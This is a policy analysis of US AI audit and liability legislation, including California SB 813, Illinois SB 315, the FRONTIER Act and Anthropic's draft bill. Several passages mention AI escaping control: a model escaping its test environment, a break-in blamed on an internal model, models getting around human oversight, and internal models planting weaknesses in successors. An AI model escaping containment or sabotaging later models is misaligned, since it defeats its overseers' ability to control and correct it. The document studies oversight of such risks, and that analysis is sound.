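The committee also expected MROs to lower their standards to win customers, and it found the checks on them weak. Each MRO would audit its own independence and report the result to the Attorney General. The only penalty for an MRO that certified dangerous models would be losing its designation.

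The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company followed good independent standards. On that argument, the defence matters most when the standards are poor, because a developer that followed good ones would probably win anyway. This is persuasive about verdicts, but even a developer that would win has to pay for the trial, and a certificate could have ended many suits early.

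Supporters replied that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate. A group of academics and civil-society experts argued that independent specialists could write strong standards while remaining accountable to the government. The bill's findings also stated that lower litigation risk would encourage investment. Supporters could also point out that the bill required "heightened care", a stricter standard than negligence law's reasonable care.

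These are good reasons to use private experts, but they do less to justify the defence, because a certifier can update its standards just as quickly if injured people keep the right to sue. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that the state should simply require AI companies to accept regulation.

Business groups opposed the bill even though it included the defence. The California Chamber of Commerce considered terms such as "heightened care" too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established standards bodies. Their opposition is weak evidence about what frontier developers wanted, because both groups represent many companies that don't train frontier models.

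### How the protection disappeared

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's successive versions. The table shows how they would have affected a suit like Reyes's.

| Version | Who would designate the private assessors | Effect on an injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, until contrary evidence appears |
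| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |
| September 2026 (signed) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case |

McNerney agreed to drop the affirmative defence, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill 10 to 0 in April 2025. The new rebuttable presumption protected only developers, so the family in the committee's example could have sued the firm that owned the cars. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

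One of the engineers' emails in Reyes's case might have been enough to rebut the presumption. The presumption would also have offered little protection against a product-liability claim, so it was worth far less to developers than the original defence.

The bill stalled in the Appropriations Committee that May. When McNerney revived it in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. Private bodies, now called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would still certify AI models, but their certificates would have no effect in a lawsuit. TechNet complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). This is the basic difficulty with a voluntary scheme that offers no relief. The same analysis repeated an old cost estimate that assumed the bill still contained the presumption, so readers could easily misread what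 the Senate passed.

In June, McNerney rewrote the bill again. A seven-member commission would now write minimum standards for complying with state law and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. The new version reserved two seats for businesses that develop or use AI, replacing the January version's ban on commissioners working for AI companies or directly owning their shares.

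The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for fields as different as health care and transport, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the state's ongoing costs would probably reach tens of millions of dollars. On 24 August, McNerney removed the commission and both sets of standards. Six days later the Assembly passed the bill 67 to 6, and the Senate approved the changes 37 to 0.

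### The law California passed

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set application requirements for IVOs, criteria for choosing them and procedures for removing them. An IVO must have shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing how to assess them. The criteria concern systems "in operation", so it is unclear how far they cover a developer's internal use.

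SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or accept an audit to operate in California, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests otherwise. The law also gives IVOs no right to see a developer's models, records or staff, so a developer can negotiate what its assessor sees.

The public may learn little from the assessments. Every year, an IVO must report its methods and any changes to its governance or funding, but not what it found at any company. The bill's 2025 versions required certifiers to report their combined results and whether developers had made the changes the certifiers prescribed.

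A developer may pay the IVO that assesses it if the payment is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. The 24 August draft ruled out any financial dependence on the company under assessment. Amendments two days later dropped that requirement but kept a ban on operational and management dependence. An IVO that earns most of its income from one developer might therefore qualify if the agency is satisfied that the money doesn't affect the IVO's judgment.

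Newsom signed a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), on the same day. It requires the Government Operations Agency to establish a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, unregistered auditors may not conduct "covered" audits, which examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. In a letter supporting SB 813, Anthropic said that IVOs would do a different job because they have the expertise to test advanced models themselves.

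Fathom and Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, also supported the final version of SB 813, and OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California's rules would diverge from national and international standards. The developers' support is weak evidence that they would accept deep inspection without legal protection, since SB 813 doesn't require them to accept any inspection.

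SB 813 and AB 1405 may matter more as preparation for later laws. California legislators had repeatedly added audit requirements to AI bills and then removed them. An early version of the state's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, would have required annual audits and given auditors any materials they reasonably needed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standards. The two laws start to provide those rules, and a future legislature could require developers to use the auditors who qualify.

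### What protection remains

The signed version of SB 813 contains no immunity, affirmative defence or presumption. The only provision that helps a defendant in an injury suit is a sentence the Assembly committee added in July. It makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if the auditor worked to a standard "identified under this chapter".

The developer could therefore cite its audit to the jury in Reyes's case as evidence that it had been careful. Reyes could answer with the engineers' emails, or show that the auditor never checked the safeguards against attacks on industrial controls. The jury would decide how much weight to give the audit. Justice Ginsburg wanted similar treatment for FDA approval in her *Riegel* dissent.

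This probably changes little because courts could already consider such evidence, but it should make an audit harder to exclude as irrelevant. The July version referred to an audit "on the system or model", but McNerney's August amendments deleted those words. A developer might now cite an audit that never examined the model the criminal used, and Reyes would have to persuade the jury to disregard it.

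An audit could also hurt the developer. A report in which the auditor had warned about the weakness the criminal exploited would be powerful evidence of negligence if Reyes obtained it. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has a reason not to commission a thorough audit, and SB 813 offers no protection to offset that risk.

The Business Software Alliance warned that the sentence could make voluntary audits a de facto expectation, according to CalMatters. A developer without an audit might look careless to a jury. But the law also provides that failing to comply with one of its standards does not by itself create liability, which should reduce the pressure to get one.

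### Illinois requires audits without offering relief

In July 2026, Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), which requires large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. A year earlier, it was uncertain whether any state could pass a law requiring frontier developers to admit outside auditors.

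The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's terms shortly before it became law. Auditors may see all materials reasonably necessary for their work. They must report any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the public gets a summary.

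The committee's detailed description includes no liability shield, presumption or other relief in return for the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway. OpenAI had also supported SB 3444, the Illinois liability shield, which would give outsiders less access than SB 315 does.

Illinois is therefore good evidence that a legislature can obtain some access without offering legal protection in return. But auditors mainly check whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety plan, which is less demanding than judging whether its models are safe. The developer also hires the auditor. It may argue that access to a model's weights, or a chance to test an unreleased version, isn't "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit. Companies that accept a yearly audit might still resist inspectors who can enter at any time.

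## Federal bills that exchange preemption of state law for audits

Congress has considered overriding state rules, including the yearly audits that Illinois requires. Under the main House bill of summer 2026, frontier developers would have undergone federal audits and been exempt from state laws on the same subjects. In November, the bill's Democratic sponsor abandoned that exchange and proposed letting states keep stronger laws.

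### Preemption without audits

The first attempts at preemption required nothing of developers in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, with no federal rules in their place. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then pursued part of the same goal without Congress. An executive order can't displace state law by itself, so in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous.

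In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If damages count as a penalty, the second restriction would end Maria Reyes's suit over a criminal's misuse of a model. The White House also opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI, so the framework offered the public little access in exchange for preemption.

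Blackburn's own bill would require somewhat more of developers. According to a summary from her office, it would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Developers would have to write safety protocols, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security, but each company would write all of these documents itself.

### The June draft

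Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act, proposed a fuller exchange in early June 2026. Their Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call reported that it would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In return, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), frontier developers would have had to disclose information about their models, obtain outside audits and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers.

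The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, defends the use of private assessors by arguing that they can adapt faster than a federal regulator. It adds that state attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and help enforce the law, so oversight would not depend on the federal government alone. Although Trahan is a Democrat, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft bill within hours of its release.

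### Three tiers of developer

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The July text, *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), places more duties on developers as they grow.

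| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months |

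All three tiers cover only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. To enter a higher tier, a company must also pass both financial thresholds. A company that had spent $20 billion on training but not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier and need no auditor. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

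The audits concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control.

### What the assessors could see

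The yearly audit tests whether a company has followed its own framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework is good enough. If a company promises in its framework that staff will review a tenth of what its internal AI agents do, an auditor would check whether they did. An IVO could conclude that a tenth is too little and recommend half.

The IVO's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO could accept a dangerous model if the expected benefits were large enough. The FDA weighs the benefits and risks of medical devices in a similar way, but for a defined use, which a general-purpose model lacks.

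The bill's access clause is strong. A very large developer must give its IVO unredacted materials and prompt access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for its work. The company may impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO must describe any important limit on what it saw. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so managers can't soften the findings before the government reads them. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

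On paper, this access goes well beyond the few weeks of black-box testing at Brundage and colleagues' first level. But a company could still dispute what is "reasonably necessary". The bill names model weights, training data and source code when it forbids states to demand access for audits, but not when it gives IVOs access. A developer might cite that difference to argue that an IVO can do its job without the weights.

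A company that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. In the earlier valuation, continuous access cost the hypothetical developer $210 million a year, so it would grant the IVO access even without a liability shield. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the penalties would be less than 1 per cent of revenue, although a court could also order it to comply.

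The bill is weaker on what happens after an IVO finds a problem. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. No clause expressly penalises a developer for rejecting an IVO's recommendation, though the Under Secretary's regulations might.

The government might also lack the staff to follow up. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the bill's definitions establishes the office responsible for all this. The bill funds the office only through fees that cover the cost of registering developers.

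### Orders to stop a model

An IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict a model, including its internal use. The first order would be provisional, taking effect when the developer received it and lasting up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to produce the evidence, but before a final order the developer could go to court only on constitutional grounds.

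A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by making small changes. The penalty could be $10 million for each day of disobedience, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

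These powers are much faster and stronger than any that examiners used against Silicon Valley Bank. Their weakness is the high threshold for using them. Poor monitoring of internal agents might not count as an *imminent* risk to more than 50 people, and the bill has no intermediate order for such a case.

### What states would lose

In exchange, the July bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas:

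- disclosure of catastrophic risks and how developers manage them
- outside audits and assessments of those risks
- reports to government about safety incidents

California's and New York's frontier AI laws fall largely within the first and third areas, and Illinois's audit requirement falls within the second. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reads the bill as preempting all three. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill covers laws already in force, but the bill also forbids states to "enforce" what it preempts, which suggests that it would preempt existing laws too.

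These are the areas through which a state could learn what happens inside a company. Read literally, the clause would let California require developers to install a particular safeguard but would bar it from requiring an inspection to confirm that they had. The June draft would have blocked a wider range of state laws, but for only three years, while the July bill has no expiry date.

In return for preemption, a state attorney general who opted in could read the incident and IVO reports and sue to collect the federal penalties. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state would have to pause its case while the federal case continued. A federal government that favoured a developer could therefore bring a case, settle it cheaply and leave the states with nothing to pursue.

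The relief would also take effect before the oversight. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, states would lose their powers that day, while large developers would have until January 2028 to hire an auditor. The deadline for hiring an IVO depends on when the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on the work. If that happened in October 2027, developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the government might not receive a first report until spring 2029.

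### Whether injured people could still sue

The July bill gives developers no immunity from injury claims. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, as well as laws on the use of AI systems, the protection of children and the government's own purchases. Reyes's suit should survive because negligence and product liability apply to every industry, and California's suit against OpenAI should survive because it also rests on general laws.

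However, the bill does not mention tort law. If Reyes argued that a careful developer would have hired an outside tester, the developer could reply that outside testing is a preempted area and that a verdict for her would impose a state requirement there, as in *Riegel*. Reyes would have the better argument, because negligence law is general. But the omission still leaves a risk like the one in *Geier*, and a one-sentence savings clause for common-law claims would remove most of that risk.

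The bill does give IVOs immunity. If the ammonia had seriously injured 60 workers, they could sue the developer but not an IVO that had carelessly overlooked the missing safeguard. They could recover from the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. They could not obtain documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal.

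There is a reasonable case for this immunity, because a small assessor could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and few organisations might accept the work without protection. But the immunity removes one of the few penalties for a lax assessment, and the remaining one, loss of the IVO's licence, depends on an understaffed federal office.

### The only federal route to stop a model

The July bill would also give developers relief from federal action by making its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would have no force, and the developer could sue.

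This procedure could greatly help a company that fears arbitrary orders, because it would guarantee written reasons, a hearing and a time limit, which an improvised order might not include. The public would also benefit if the procedure stopped an administration from punishing a developer it disliked by calling its model dangerous.

The clause would leave officials with the fewest legal tools against the greatest dangers, because they could still use other laws against a model that presented a lesser danger. That is acceptable only if the one remaining tool works well. If the Secretary of Commerce refused to act, no other federal official could do so, though states could still ask a court for an order under general law, as Florida did against OpenAI.

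### Objections from both sides

Safety groups mostly liked the audits and disliked the preemption. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called the July bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, preferred it to the June draft but still opposed preempting state safeguards. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but doesn't protect employees who do so from being fired.

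The break-in at Hugging Face hardened this opposition. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by government, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor. They argued that Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

Industry groups and many Republicans wanted broader preemption. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a plan from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was still arguing for one rulebook in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade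 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The argument that preemption is needed to avoid a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier developers than for most businesses, because there are few of them, they are rich, and the existing state laws are similar. California gives them 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines. Compliance would become difficult if states imposed incompatible requirements or each required its own auditor.

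Senate negotiators considered a different exchange. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report in September that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires more of a developer than an audit because it covers how the company behaves, not only what it reveals. But without a right of inspection, the government might learn of a breach only after an accident.

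### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and said it reflected policies the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The draft also relied on private evaluators, which developers could pay as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator only had to register with the Commerce Department and certify its own fitness. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicting that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. SB 813's critics had the same fear about its certifiers. The FRONTIER Act at least has a government official license IVOs and set minimum requirements for them.

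The two bills use similar thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but differ on who must go to court. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order, which the developer can then challenge in court. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge first, and the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

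An independent judge would protect developers from political retaliation, a legitimate concern. But the Hugging Face break-in lasted about two and a half days, and a court would struggle to decide a contested technical case in that time. A short provisional order that a judge reviews within days would address both retaliation and delay better than either bill does.

Anthropic's preemption clause would have displaced the same state laws and also stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could have blocked Florida's request to halt OpenAI's development work. Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules.

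Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, failures to contain a model and AI systems that do AI research. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft. The company's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption language was not precise enough.

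### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision makes the federal requirements a minimum instead of a maximum, so Illinois could keep its audit requirement and California could demand more. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan has said they are still talking.

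On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes the act as a floor, and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors released draft text on 2 December.

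*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two proposals with the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who examines developers | How government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Private auditors and licensed IVOs | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Blocked in three areas |
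| Anthropic's draft, October | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Court order | Blocked, including state orders to suspend a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Government power to block dangerous models | Allowed |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Refusal to approve release | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Emergency order, or a block on release | Allowed |

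The SAFE AI Act would give overseers the deepest access of the five. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, somewhat like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, now tests models by agreement with developers. Under the act, it could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

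The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That fits the Hugging Face break-in well. The provision may not help Reyes, because the model in her case did what the criminal asked. The draft's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would take 18 months to start.

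### What developers would still gain

Preemption is valuable to developers mostly because it prevents a state from later passing a much stricter law, such as one that lets inspectors halt a release. A federal floor still allows such laws, so it gives developers little of the savings they hoped for. Audit fees are a smaller part of those savings. If all 50 states demanded a separate first-level audit at Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate of $600,000, the total would be $30 million a year, which is what three days of delay would cost the hypothetical developer.

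Developers would keep some smaller benefits. A credible federal scheme might persuade states that they needn't write their own. Good reports from an IVO could reassure customers and insurers and help show a jury that the company took care. Clear procedures for emergency orders would also make the government more predictable, especially if the final bill keeps the July version's exclusivity clause.

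The revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act make oversight compulsory, so they are closer to ordinary regulation than to a trade. Their benefits would not persuade a reluctant company to volunteer for government evaluators in its offices, and the relief is mainly a way to win votes in Congress.

### Before the new Congress

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Any not enacted before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will expire, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control that Congress, which would improve the prospects for a federal floor that states could exceed. But a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to advance. Republicans could therefore ask for preemption again in exchange for their support. Of the three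 newest proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

The SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which may be before Congress acts. If developers comply, Congress would have less reason to offer preemption in return for an audit alone. It could limit any relief to bills that secure what an executive deadline can't, such as a statutory right for assessors to enter the company and penalties for keeping them out.

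## Whether the AI bills reach models used only inside the company

Many AI bills impose their main duties when a developer releases a model, so those duties may not cover a model used only inside the company. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face break-in mainly on such a model.

### Bills written for products on sale

The first draft of SB 813, from March 2025, let each private certifier decide in its plan whether to examine internal models. The bill's affirmative defence might have covered such models anyway. A developer might have obtained a certificate for an internal model and used it to defeat a claim by someone the model injured during a test.

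The signed law is about assessors who can evaluate AI systems "in operation". An agent that writes code for a developer's staff is operating in the ordinary sense of the word, but a model still in training probably isn't. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 version would also have had a state commission write standards for foreseeable risks from a system's development. McNerney removed that provision before the bill passed, and the remaining wording matters little while audits are voluntary.

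Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect AI developers from liability when professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use the developers' tools to serve clients. Suppose a doctor asks a tool for a drug dose, the tool suggests ten times too much, and the doctor prescribes it. The patient could still sue the doctor, but the developer would be immune if it had met the bill's conditions.

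To qualify for the immunity, the developer must publish a description of the model's training, testing and limits, along with the specification that sets its intended behaviour. It must also tell professionals about known failures and update the documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered failure. The developer would lose the immunity through recklessness, fraud or wilful misconduct.

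This makes some sense for doctors, who are trained to check a tool's answer and already owe their patients a duty of care. But the developer writes the documents, and the bill gives nobody the right to check them against its records. The bill also doesn't cover internal use, because a developer's engineers aren't serving clients when they use a model to build its successor. The company therefore has no immunity to earn and no reason to publish anything. The bill wouldn't affect Maria Reyes's suit either, because the criminal who attacked the warehouse was not a professional serving a client.

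### What California already collects

SB 53, the frontier AI law California enacted in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" inside the company. The framework must also address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

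Every three months, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of those internal risks. SB 53 already included this requirement, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June 2026 federal draft with state laws, treats the draft's similar reporting channel as an addition to what states require.

The company writes the summaries, which are confidential, and can choose another reasonable schedule for them by notifying the office in writing. The California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to report or breaks its own framework. But the law gives the office no power to enter the company or test the model, so an official who received a reassuring summary would have little to compare it with.

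SB 53 is even weaker on accidents. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face break-in caused neither.

### The FRONTIER Act's split

The July text of the FRONTIER Act treats internal use differently depending on the duty. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it "deploys" the model, which means supplying it to third parties. Giving the model to an outsider mainly to help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. This exception is sensible for testers, since companies might otherwise avoid inviting them, but it also lets contractors work with an unreleased model before the public knows about it.

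Other duties in the U.S. House of Representatives text apply whether or not the company ever releases the model.

| Duty | Which developers | Does it cover a model that is never released? |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on the model | All | No |
| Report of a serious incident | All | Yes |
| Obeying an emergency order | All | Yes |
| Published safety framework and yearly audit | Large and very large | Yes |
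| Quarterly summary of internal-use risks | Large and very large | Yes |
| Assessment by an IVO | Very large | Yes |

Suppose a very large developer finishes training a model on 1 March, gives it to its staff the next day and releases it on 1 September, when the public report would be due. If the company sends its quarterly summary on 31 March, the government could hear about the internal risks five months before that report. The IVO could examine the model in the meantime, and would have seven days to send a further report if it decided that the new model invalidated an earlier favourable finding.

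But none of these provisions requires an outsider to test the model before staff start using it. The company must explain in its framework how it decides on internal use, but it makes the decision itself. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap by requiring tests before internal use. The MONITOR Act relies on refusing approval for release, which comes too late if staff have already used the model for months.

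The quarterly summaries are stronger than California's in one respect, because a developer needs the Under Secretary's agreement to change the schedule. One weakness is that the bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers the public reports but not these summaries. A general federal law against lying to the government would probably still apply, but prosecutors would have to prove a crime.

In an emergency order, the Commerce Secretary could restrict only some uses of a model, such as by forbidding a developer to use it for AI research while letting staff use it to answer customers' emails. This power is more realistic than the power to shut the model down, but it requires the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

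The sponsors clearly had internal accidents in mind. In a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, referred to a model that had just escaped its developer's test environment and argued that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would only partly achieve this. It makes a loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt, so the government would learn of one within 72 hours. But the reports would be confidential, and the annual account to Congress would contain only combined, anonymous information.

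Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models. The July text prescribes no method of containment. It also omits the June draft's whistleblower protections, which the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as that draft's best-designed provision. The omission matters most for unreleased models, because employees may be the only people who know that something has gone wrong.

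### Models below the computing threshold

These duties in the FRONTIER Act apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 uses the same threshold. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that had advanced the frontier.

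The act imposes duties only on frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained at least one model above the threshold, and those duties cover only their models above it. In a June essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory outside testing of models above "a threshold of compute". If Congress set that threshold at 10²⁶, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 would be exempt.

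The July text counts the operations used in the original training run and any later training of the same model. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and another 5 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the bill covers the improved model.

Suppose the developer trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and uses its answers to train a smaller one, which takes 4 × 10²⁵. The bill covers the large model but probably not the small one, because the definition doesn't expressly count the computing used to produce training data. Staff may use the small model most, since it costs less to run. An emergency order against the large model would also apply to later models trained substantially on its outputs, whatever their size, but the Secretary would first have to find that the large model itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

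The gap will grow as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled in a year, abilities that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to produce would take 5 × 10²⁵ a year later. A model trained with the smaller amount would be just as dangerous, but the bill would not cover it.

Officials could not correct this under the July text. The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years, aiming to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and to account for better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise it. This doesn't look like a drafting mistake, because the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also describes a power to "increase" the thresholds.

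A computing threshold lets a company work out before training starts whether the law will apply, whereas a test of dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. Sponsors may also have feared that a future official would lower the threshold until it covered universities and small firms. But the bill already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue and spending. It could apply those duties to every general-purpose model that such a company uses for AI research, however little computing it took to train, without affecting small firms.

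The revenue tests create another gap, because a company that uses its best model only internally may have little revenue. It could then stay in the July text's lowest tier and not have to provide quarterly summaries. The June draft was weaker here because, as Future of Privacy Forum notes, it excluded any company with revenue of $50 million or less from the definition of a frontier developer.

The July wording remains the best guide to these details until the full text of the November revision appears. The revision's federal floor would still help, because a state could adopt a lower computing threshold or require inspections of smaller models.

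### Why a liability shield buys little internal access

A liability shield helps a company only if someone could otherwise sue it. A released model has millions of users and potential victims, but an internal model mostly harms the company itself, for example by corrupting an experiment so that the work is lost. If an internal model plants a weakness in a later model, victims may eventually have a claim over the later model, but they would struggle to trace the weakness back to the internal one. Outsiders seldom have a claim until an internal model acts outside the company, as happened at Hugging Face.

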